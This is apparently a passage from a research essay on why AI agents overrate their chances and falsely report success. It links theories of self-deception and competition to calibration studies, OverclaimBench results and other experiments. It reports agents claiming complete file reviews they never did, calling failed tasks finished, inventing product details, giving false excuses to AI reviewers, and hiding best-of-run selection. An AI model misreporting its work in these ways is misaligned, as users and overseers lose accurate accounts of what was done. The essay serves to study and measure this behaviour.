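Individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model don't bluff. They can't see a rival's bias or announce their own, so overconfidence benefits them only through how they act. In Robert Trivers's older theory, by contrast, self-deception helps because of its effect on an audience. Trivers proposed in 1976 that animals that are good at detecting deceit create pressure for others to deceive better, and that one way to do so is to hide the truth from oneself. People who believe their own boasts won't give themselves away as knowing liars might. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds that self-deception also spares the deceiver the mental effort of lying.

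Pinker accepts this theory where there is an audience to fool, but he distinguishes self-deception from simple error. To deceive itself, a mind needs both an accurate and an inaccurate representation of the same thing, and the part with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. An agent with a single, inflated estimate of its chances is only biased. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed models' activations and found information about success that was mostly not reflected in the models' stated confidence, which resembles the first half of Pinker's condition. They didn't test whether anything in the models kept that information out of their answers.

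It's also unclear what would give a lying agent away, since it has no shaky voice and its customers usually see only finished text. A pressure like the one Trivers described could arise if a developer read the agents' reasoning and discarded any that admitted a failure there but claimed success in the report. This would favour agents that report failures honestly, but also agents that don't notice their failures and agents that notice them but don't mention them in their reasoning.

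Trivers's theory also leaves unexplained why listeners believe sincere boasts, since they should learn not to trust them if people often deceive themselves. Dawson and de Meza's *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* tries to explain this. According to the University of Bath's summary, *Why evolution made us overconfident*, the paper argues that overconfidence works as a costly signal. Acting on an inflated self-image has harmful consequences, which makes the display credible, and a hidden aversion to losses keeps people from taking fatal risks. This would work badly for agents that lose nothing by being wrong, since a weak agent can write "95% confident" as easily as a strong one.

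*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) adds bluffing to a contest among individuals who interact mainly with their neighbours. Bluffing and overconfidence can spread together in this model, and high real ability can support both. The model penalises bluffers whose rivals expose them, which its designers considered necessary for realism, but markets for AI agents don't always have such a penalty.

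### Who pays when an agent fails

One might apply the contest model to AI agents by treating r as the revenue from a job and c as the seller's loss when its agent takes the job and fails. The customer may bear most of the damage. Suppose a repair is worth $10 to the customer, who pays that amount only if it works, and a failed repair does $40 of damage. If the seller has to cover all the damage, taking the job is profitable only when the chance of success is above 80%. If the seller is liable for only $2, the threshold falls to about 17%. A job with a 50% chance of success is then profitable for the seller, although on average the attempt does more harm than good.

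This is a decision about which jobs to take, so the agent could make it with accurate estimates. The pressure to report inflated ones comes from customers, who would presumably turn down an agent that admitted to a 50% chance of success. A refund guarantee or liability for damage would weaken that pressure by raising the seller's cost. In Johnson and Fowler's terms, it would lower r/c, and selection would favour underconfidence if the cost were high enough.

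In the biological contest, the stronger individual wins every fight, whatever either one believes, but a market may give the job to the weaker agent because it made the bolder claim. The model therefore understates the advantage of exaggeration when customers can't check claims. When they can try both products on their own code and keep the better one, the model is little help in understanding exaggeration, because claims hardly matter. Many real cases fall in between. A customer can see whether a login page works, but may not discover a security flaw until months later, if ever.

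Competition can favour overconfidence in another way when only the top performers survive. In van Veelen and Nowak's roulette example, people who think they are good at the game lose money on average, but the biggest winners are still people who played a lot. Similarly, if a company watches twenty agents attempt one spectacular task and buys the most impressive, it may choose an agent that took a reckless approach and got lucky. Testing each agent on many tasks and counting the failures would reduce this risk.

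### Whether natural selection applies to AI agents

In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals pass their bias unchanged to their copies, but the successor to a popular AI product may behave quite differently. An agent's bias could pass to later agents through copied weights, instructions such as "be confident", or training on text that earlier agents wrote.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI agents because they meet Lewontin's conditions for it. They will vary because companies, governments and individuals will adapt them to their own needs. Each version will resemble earlier ones because developers will modify or imitate what worked. And some versions will spread more than others. Web browsers changed this way without biological reproduction, as rivals copied features that had made other browsers popular. Hendrycks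 thinks a generation could last only minutes for AI systems that design their successors.

He expects appearing useful to be one of the traits that spread. An agent that persuades its owner it is more useful than it is may survive as well as one that is useful. He also thinks agents with loose rules will tend to beat agents with strict ones, because an agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it.

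Even if the three conditions hold, the conclusion may not follow, because the conditions don't determine which traits will spread. If customers measure results, they may favour agents that turn down jobs they can't do. Hendrycks also predicts "selfish" agents, but he uses the word for any behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, intended or not. An agent that replaces a worker can count as selfish even if it does the job perfectly and reports its work honestly, so his prediction could come true without any increase in overclaiming.

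People also control this process more than they control evolution in the wild. A developer can measure how often a version overclaims and decide not to release it, just as a dog breeder can refuse to breed from an aggressive dog. Hendrycks replies that competition weakens this control. A company that checks everything its agents do will be slower than its rivals, and months without visible trouble will make the checks seem unnecessary. That is plausible for failures nobody sees, but less convincing for overclaiming that drives customers away. He doesn't base his argument on measurements of competing agents, so we can't use it to judge how strong the pressure is.

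### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models are trained to win over an audience. They used two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

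For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, gave their thoughts on both and chose the one they preferred. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou then trained the model to produce the more popular message, along with the reasoning that had led to it. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts on both messages.

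The trained models then competed against their original versions on new material. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content. In the table, a gain of 6.3 means the trained model won 56.3% of contests. The other columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Model and training | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Election gain | Disinformation (elections) | Social media gain | Disinformation (social media) |
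|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91 → 1.43 | 2.4 | 5.70 → 6.97 | 5.4 | 1.66 → 3.97 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 3.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 7.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28 → 2.41 | 4.2 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 2.8 | 7.78 → 6.64 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 | 4.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 2.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama its 6.3-point gain, while text feedback raised its rate of misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%. That is about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the checker three times, and in two of those runs the rate was the same before and after training, so this increase could easily be noise.

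Other results are stronger. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled with text feedback, and the rate was almost identical in all three runs of the checker. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, education and income rather than by personality, Llama's rate of misrepresentation with text feedback rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training was above every run before it. But Llama's disinformation on social media fell with both audiences, and with the second audience disinformation in elections did not change on average.

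In one of the sales examples, the original model pitched a Garmin watch case without mentioning what it was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it said the case was silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. The simulated customers chose between pitches without seeing that description and never received a case they could return, so in terms of the claim-or-hedge model, the detection rate was close to zero.

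Real buyers can look things up, so they might punish false claims, as El and Zou acknowledge. In a test with people, participants preferred pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This confirms that the training made pitches more appealing to humans, but it doesn't show that invented details were the reason. If AI assistants do more of the shopping, simulated buyers may become fairly realistic, and much would depend on whether those assistants check sellers' claims.

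These experiments measured claims about products, candidates and news, not about the models' own abilities. A model can make up a product detail, such as a silicone watch case, without having any view of its own abilities. To test the link to self-assessment, researchers could have agents bid for software repairs and train them on the winning bids. The agents would then attempt the repairs, and their stated chances of success would be compared with the results. Some customers would see only the bids, while others would also see each agent's record, and the penalty for a failed repair would vary. If competition inflates self-reports in the way these theories suggest, the inflation should be greatest where customers can't see the record and the penalty is small.

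## How well agents' predictions of success match their results

Researchers have already run part of this experiment, without the bidding. They asked agents to estimate their chances of success, had them attempt the tasks, and compared the estimates with the results. Most of these studies used programming tasks, where automated tests can show whether an attempt succeeded.

### Estimates before the work

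In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in a single attempt, and told it not to solve the task yet. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model then attempted the task in a separate session. The researchers switched off reasoning in models that had it, so that these models couldn't solve the task before giving an estimate.

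Every model tested from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates separated solved tasks from failed ones better than chance. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models did no better on overconfidence or AUROC. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. But AUROC started low in that family, and most Claude models still scored lower than several Llama and GPT models.

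The improvement in AUROC is the more interesting of the two Claude trends. A model that gives the same estimates as its predecessor but solves more tasks is automatically less overconfident, though its AUROC doesn't necessarily improve.

Much of this discrimination could come from recognizing tasks that are hard for any model. Excluding the two newest models, 271 tasks were solved by every model and 193 by none, so the result on about 41% of the tasks did not depend on which of these models tried.

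In one example from *Blind Spots*, the large model GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success before attempting a task called token-auth-websocket. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. In a second example, on a different task, GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times out of 32, while Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once. The small model's lower estimate on the second task may reflect some information about its own limits, or just a task description that sounds harder. *Blind Spots* presents both examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

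### Estimates during the work

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues followed agents through 499 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than success. They tested ten models or model settings, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and all ten were overconfident.

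The final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first ones in only four of the ten cases, all of them OpenAI models. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each repair. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

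The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a repair and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence climbed faster on repairs that would succeed than on repairs that would fail. Suppose a model's confidence starts at 70% on repairs that will succeed and 60% on those that will fail, reaches 90% and 65% after a few steps, and ends at 92% and 90%. Its confidence would distinguish the two kinds well early on, but hardly at all by the end. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better again when the researchers asked them to reflect on the repair they had submitted. They apparently still had the information for a better estimate late in the work, but their running estimates didn't account for it.

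Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro, which on average required changes to 107 lines in about four files. The table shows the average estimated chance of success at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
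| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The overconfidence is far too large to be chance, but the AUROC figures are imprecise because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 repairs. For estimates made after the work, the 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, the AUROC for guessing, so neither model was shown to do better than that. All three models told successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information then. None of these differences is individually statistically significant.

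Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an assessor can become more confident after seeing a finished repair just because it looks plausible. In one task, an agent had to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Beforehand, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the setting's exact internal name. After seeing the repair, the assessor raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the repair failed.

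Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. These drops were little help in identifying which attempts would fail, because the average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points).

Claude's average estimate in the table also moved more than it should have. It fell from 64% to 17%, then jumped to 61% once the repair was complete. Claude succeeded on 27% of the repairs, so a well-calibrated assessor's estimates would average 27% at every point. New information would raise some estimates and lower others, but these changes would cancel out on average. Claude's estimates seem to have depended on how finished the work looked, which is weak evidence of whether it would pass the tests.

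In Barkan and colleagues' study, the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while in Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The studies used different models and repairs, and they also measured confidence differently. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues gave the record of the work to a separate run of the same model and told it to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

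That separate run had no access to the working agent's internal state beyond what the record showed. Any other model could have read the same record, so even very accurate assessments would not count as introspection in Song and colleagues' sense. The experiment tests whether a model can judge work of the kind it produces.

### Asking for bugs

All three models became less overconfident when told to look for bugs in the finished repairs they were assessing. GPT's estimates of success dropped about equally for successful and failed repairs, but the instruction may have helped the other two models tell them apart. Gemini's estimates dropped by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

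Looking for bugs can help an assessor predict whether a repair will work. In one case, a library catalogue was failing to return a certain identifier, and a one-line repair that added it to a list of fields to fetch failed. An ordinary assessor had found the change plausible and given it an 85% chance of working. An assessor that was looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the field again, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

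Looking for bugs also made the three models agree less. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the repairs, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the repairs, and 38% of those predictions were right. A user who asks several models for a second opinion could therefore take their agreement as confirmation when all of them are too optimistic.

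Favouring their own work can't be the main reason models overrate repairs, because they are overconfident about other models' repairs too. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 repairs by having GPT and Gemini assess each other's work. GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models may have found GPT's repairs more convincing, and GPT did succeed more often overall.

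### Difficulty, and the comparison with people

People are overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in eleven models. Over several sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%, with the most overconfidence on hard questions. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely. When questions get harder, accuracy drops more than confidence does, so overconfidence grows even if the models don't have a flattering self-image.

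Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, so the difficulty varied while the task stayed the same. The researchers could calculate the true probability from official life tables. For the hardest version, within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

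Michael and colleagues then measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 1 would mean that confidence did not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 that it fell as much as difficulty rose. The average slope was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. Reasoning helped much more here than on the software repairs that Barkan and colleagues studied, perhaps because a model can work out life expectancy from statistics it has learned but has no such statistics for its own repairs.

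The same explanation should apply to agents, since the repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' study were hard for all three models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also compared standard and hard tasks. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from −3 to 41 percentage points across twelve models on the standard tasks, and from 20 to 63 points on the hard ones.

But task difficulty doesn't fully explain overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks on one command-line benchmark and 62% on a harder one, while its average estimate fell from about 86% to about 77%. Because the estimate fell nearly as much as the success rate, overconfidence grew only from 13 to 15 points. For the two small models, it grew from 22 to 24 points and from 38 to 41. All three models gave lower estimates on the harder benchmark, but their estimates were too high on both.

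In a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues, people and four language models did the same tasks. They answered trivia questions, predicted the results of football games and the Academy Awards, and identified drawings in a game like Pictionary. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand and had similar success rates. When asked afterwards how well they had done, only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates. One of the models, Gemini, did worst but reported having done best, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*.

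Barkan and colleagues note that the models in that study told their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better, and about as well as the models did on the Python tasks. So overconfidence before a task is not unique to AI. Cash and colleagues found that people differed from models after the task, when people made better use of the experience of having done it. But these tasks were short, and Barkan and colleagues didn't have programmers do the same repairs because it would have been too expensive. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues compared three older models with earlier findings about people and found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

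### Models from 2026

All the agents that Barkan and Kaddour and their colleagues tested are now several generations old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies whether agents can judge and control how long they work, but it also reports preliminary experiments in which newer agents rated their finished work. The agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, without internet access. Each then estimated its score from 0 to 100 on a set of hidden tests.

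Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little relation to their real scores. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier write-up of the project, reports the gap as 7 points. Claude Opus 5 underrated its work by 11 to 15 points.

Opus 5's underestimation of its own performance looks like a reversal but may have a simple explanation. The average ratings in the table are estimates, calculated by adding the reported error to the actual score or subtracting it from that score.

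| Model | Actual score | Error in self-rating | Implied self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | +20 | about 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | +20 | about 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | +7 | about 89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | −11 to −15 | 82 to 86 |

The actual scores differ by 36 points, but the self-ratings differ by less than 10. A model that rated itself 85 every time would look overconfident if it scored 65 and modest if it scored 97. Opus 5 was 3 points short of a perfect score, so it could have overrated itself by at most 3 points. The comparison is rough, because the first two models rated themselves before they stopped working and the last two did so in reply to a follow-up question. Still, it shows that models can go from overrating to underrating themselves because their work improves, without any change in self-knowledge.

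The ratings varied somewhat. When rebuilding the programming language PHP, Opus 5 scored 7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.5, and both rated themselves at about 70, lower than usual. But GPT-5.6 Sol rated itself in the mid-90s on several other programs that scored below 50.

During testing, however, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

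Newer models are still poor at telling correct from incorrect work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published in November 2026, tested ten models as reviewers. Opus 5.5 accepted 92% of the correct items and 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra was far stricter, but it accepted 42% of the correct items and 40% of the wrong ones, so its strictness carried almost no information. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is

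½ + ½ × (share of correct items accepted − share of wrong items accepted)

which gives about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 had the best discrimination of the ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). These are verdicts on whether work is correct, not predictions of the models' own success. Even so, an agent with this weakness would have trouble spotting its own mistakes after a repair.

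### Overconfident about tasks, modest about ability

Variengien asked recent models to predict their scores on a capability index and found that they underestimate their general capability, even though they are overconfident about particular tasks. If a model used one stored estimate of its ability to answer both kinds of question, we would expect both answers to be too high or both too low.

The two answers probably draw on different information. When asked about its general capability, a model has little to go on except what it has read about AI systems, most of which were weaker. For a particular repair, it can judge how manageable the description and code look. In Kaddour and colleagues' opening example, the first assessor justified its 72% by pointing out that the problem was clear and the solution followed existing patterns in the code. A model can give either answer without knowing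 how often it has succeeded at similar repairs, and a record of those results would help correct both errors.

Judging a task by its appearance would tend to produce overconfidence, because a task can be hard even when each part looks easy. If a repair has four independent parts and an agent has a 75% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all four right is 32%. An agent that reported its confidence in a typical part would give the whole repair a 75% chance of success. Nobody has shown that agents make this mistake, but it would produce a gap about as large as the ones Kaddour and colleagues found.

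Agents also rely on general expectations when they estimate how long they will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 took close to that, averaging 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5 averaged only 17.5. An agent can therefore underestimate its speed even when it overestimates its results. In a separate test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that a skilled human would need three to four times as long as they would, and that "a frontier AI agent" would need slightly longer than they would. These estimates evidently reflect some expectation that AI is faster than people, and they slightly favor the model making them.

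Training could also cause the mismatch. Reinforcement learning may often score what an agent writes about the task it has just done, but rarely what it writes about its overall ability, so only its reports about specific tasks would become inflated. If so, an agent should rate its own chances well above those of another, equally capable agent on the same task. If the estimates instead come from how the task looks, the two ratings should be nearly the same.

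Blandfort and Pawar's exam results mostly fit the second prediction, since models that saw the exact questions overrated AI agents in general nearly as much as themselves. Researchers could look for the mismatch in software repairs by asking an agent to estimate its chance of success on each of 100 tasks. In a separate session, they would give the agent only a description of such tasks and ask how many of 100 it would solve. If the individual estimates added up to 73 expected successes and the overall prediction was 40, the agent would not be using one consistent estimate of its ability.

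## Whether false reports of success come from ignorance or from learned presentation

Most people who use an agent never ask it for a probability. They read its final report, which usually says the work is done. When that report is false, the agent may not know it failed. It may have information about the failure, in its record or its activations, but not use it when writing the report. Or it may know it failed and deliberately say otherwise.

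Any of these causes could produce the same false statement, so researchers can't tell them apart by reading the reports more closely. They have to change something and see how the agent responds.

| What researchers could do | If the agent doesn't know | If it has the information but doesn't use it | If it misreports knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question about the work, with no new checks allowed | It repeats the false claim | It admits the failure | It may do either, depending on what it expects to gain |
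| Probe its activations while it writes the report | No sign of the failure | A sign of the failure | A sign of the failure |
| Train it to find faults better | False reports decline | Little change | Little change |
| Tell it that someone will check everything | Little change | Little change, unless it looks at the record again | False reports decline |

The last test is the least reliable, because a learned habit can also be sensitive to mentions of auditors. Most existing studies included no controlled version of these tests, but their results still make some explanations more likely than others.

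### Claims checked against the record

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security problems, reviewing a company's server configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Eight proprietary models worked in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models worked in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each task's files fit within every model's input limit, all the tools worked, and the prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

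A file counted as touched if a single line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted leaving them untouched.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading |
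|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| Four open-weight models | 244 | 61 | 33 | 150 | 75% |
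| **All models** | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

"Misleading" covers both silence about the gap and a false claim of completeness. (Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code.)

The design makes it possible to count overclaims without judging intent. An agent overclaims if it reports reading a file that its record shows it never opened, regardless of what it believed or how good its review was. People who disagree about whether a language model can lie can still agree on the count. The count alone can't distinguish ignorance from deception, but some of the other results help.

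Smyth and colleagues found that false claims were roughly as common when an agent had covered under a tenth of the material as when it had covered almost everything. If agents had simply lost track of a file or two, most of the false claims would have come after nearly complete reviews. An agent that had read so little only needed to look back at its own tool calls, which were in its input, so it very likely could have known, although it may never have looked.

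Ignorance is more plausible when an agent hands parts of the review to subagents, other agents that it starts and that report back to it. It then has to rely on what they say they read. In the system card for Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In a second experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to delegate in half the runs and forbade it in the other half. Delegation made complete reviews more common. But about half of the incomplete delegated reviews still included a false claim of completeness, and incomplete reviews by Claude models were misleading more often with delegation than without it.

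Delegation can't explain all the false claims, because Opus 5 made 36 in the main experiment and apparently doesn't delegate unless asked. The more capable models in both families were also no more honest about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones, though one would expect them to be if the problem were keeping track of the work.

The false claims also hid defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they hadn't. By these figures, agents had not read all the necessary lines for about four in five of the defects they missed. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), probably in part because admissions were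 more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. Differences between tasks could also explain some of the gap between agents that made false claims and those that touched every file.

The rates apply to long, tedious reviews rather than to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

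### When the failure is hard to see

Ignorance seems to better explain some false reports of success on simple web tasks. A developer working alone ran a browser agent 160 times, 20 times for each combination of four tasks and two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. A separate program compared the final web page with a success condition that the agent never saw. The agent never reported failure. In 91 runs it failed but reported success, and in five more it ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion.

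Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b both logged in to a website correctly every time and almost always failed a task that required counting elements on a page. On a deletion task, Mistral Small falsely reported success in 12 of 20 runs and gpt-oss-120b in 2.

Other runs with a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, show how an agent can miss its own failure. After logging in, the agent correctly took the new "Logout" link as proof of success, but then clicked it. The page showed "Login" again, and the agent's final report cited that link as evidence that it had logged in. It failed this way in 34 of 89 runs. When the developer added three links above "Logout", so that it was no longer the first link on the page, the agent didn't fail in any of 26 runs. The extra click seems to have been a habit that caused failure only when it landed on "Logout".

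The agents could admit an obvious failure. When the developer cleared the browser's cookies halfway through the login task, Mistral Small ended up back at the login page and said so in 18 of 20 runs. It therefore does not claim success regardless of what it sees, though it might still have a weaker habit of reporting success unless something on the page plainly contradicts it.

These results come from small models on short tasks. The developer also found five measurement errors in the test program, and nobody else has repeated the runs.

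### Asking the agent whether it finished

Greenblatt writes in his essay for Redwood Research that when agents stopped early and presented the task as finished, he would ask whether they had completed the full instructions. They typically said at once that they hadn't.

He saw the same behavior with other faults. One agent ran a script to set up some development machines, and the script printed errors showing it had failed. The agent reported that the task was done, and acknowledged the failure only when he found that the machines didn't work and asked about it. Another agent built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but they gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. It named the problem immediately when he asked whether it noticed any issues.

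The agents may have had this information when they wrote their reports and left it out. The failed script is the best example, because the error messages were in the agent's record before it wrote its report.

The question may also have prompted a new check. A language model can draw on its whole input again for every word it writes, so it can discover a gap in the record while answering, even if it never registered the gap while writing the report. A quick answer therefore doesn't prove that the model already knew. This could easily have happened with the flawed questions, since "do you notice any issues?" was the first request to look for faults. Greenblatt is unsure how available the knowledge was. When he questioned some agents' excuses for stopping, they agreed that they had been looking for a reason to stop. He thought their agreement was little more informative than another AI's reading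 of the same transcript would have been.

Or the agents may have been agreeing with a user who sounded doubtful. People seldom ask "did you finish?" about work that looks finished, and models sometimes abandon even correct answers when a user pushes back. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes took a request for review as a hint that something was wrong, and one repeatedly asked him where the problem was when there was none. But an agent that was only agreeing could say "no, I didn't finish", not accurately describe the flaw in a dataset.

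Researchers could measure how often an agent admits to skipping work merely because it agrees with the question by asking the same question after complete and incomplete work. If an agent says it skipped something after 90% of its incomplete reviews but only 10% of its complete ones, it can tell the two apart. If it says so after 90% of both, it is just agreeing. OverclaimBench would be well suited to this test because its records show which reviews were complete. Smyth and colleagues left out follow-up questions so that agents would be less likely to realize they were being tested. It would be harder to distinguish what an agent already knew from what it found by checking after it was asked, because any question can prompt a check. Researchers would have to look for signs of the skipped work in the agent's activations while it wrote its ordinary report.

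Greenblatt also required agents to print a sentence before they could stop, saying that they had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. They sometimes printed it when it was false. Admitting that the work was unfinished at that point would have meant doing more of it, which was not necessarily the case when he asked after they had stopped. The agents also often gave AI reviewers excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist, but were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something was missing. If they had been unaware of the missing work, reminders from AI reviewers and human users should have helped about equally.

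### Research reports that overstate the findings

Agents that do research make some false claims because they misunderstand their results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The agent set the limit on the length of the evaluated models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This looks like ignorance, because an agent that understood the mistake could have raised the limit and repeated the runs. However, a striking finding also makes for a more impressive report than a faulty setup.

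*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. An agent that presented such work as ready to use would be overstating its quality, whether or not the agent knew the work fell short.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings of InnovationEval, another Epoch AI project. The agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Picking the best run can create an apparent improvement by chance alone. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 will on average score about 1.9 points above their mean. Without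 the selection that fell outside the task's rules, little of the agents' claimed improvement remained.

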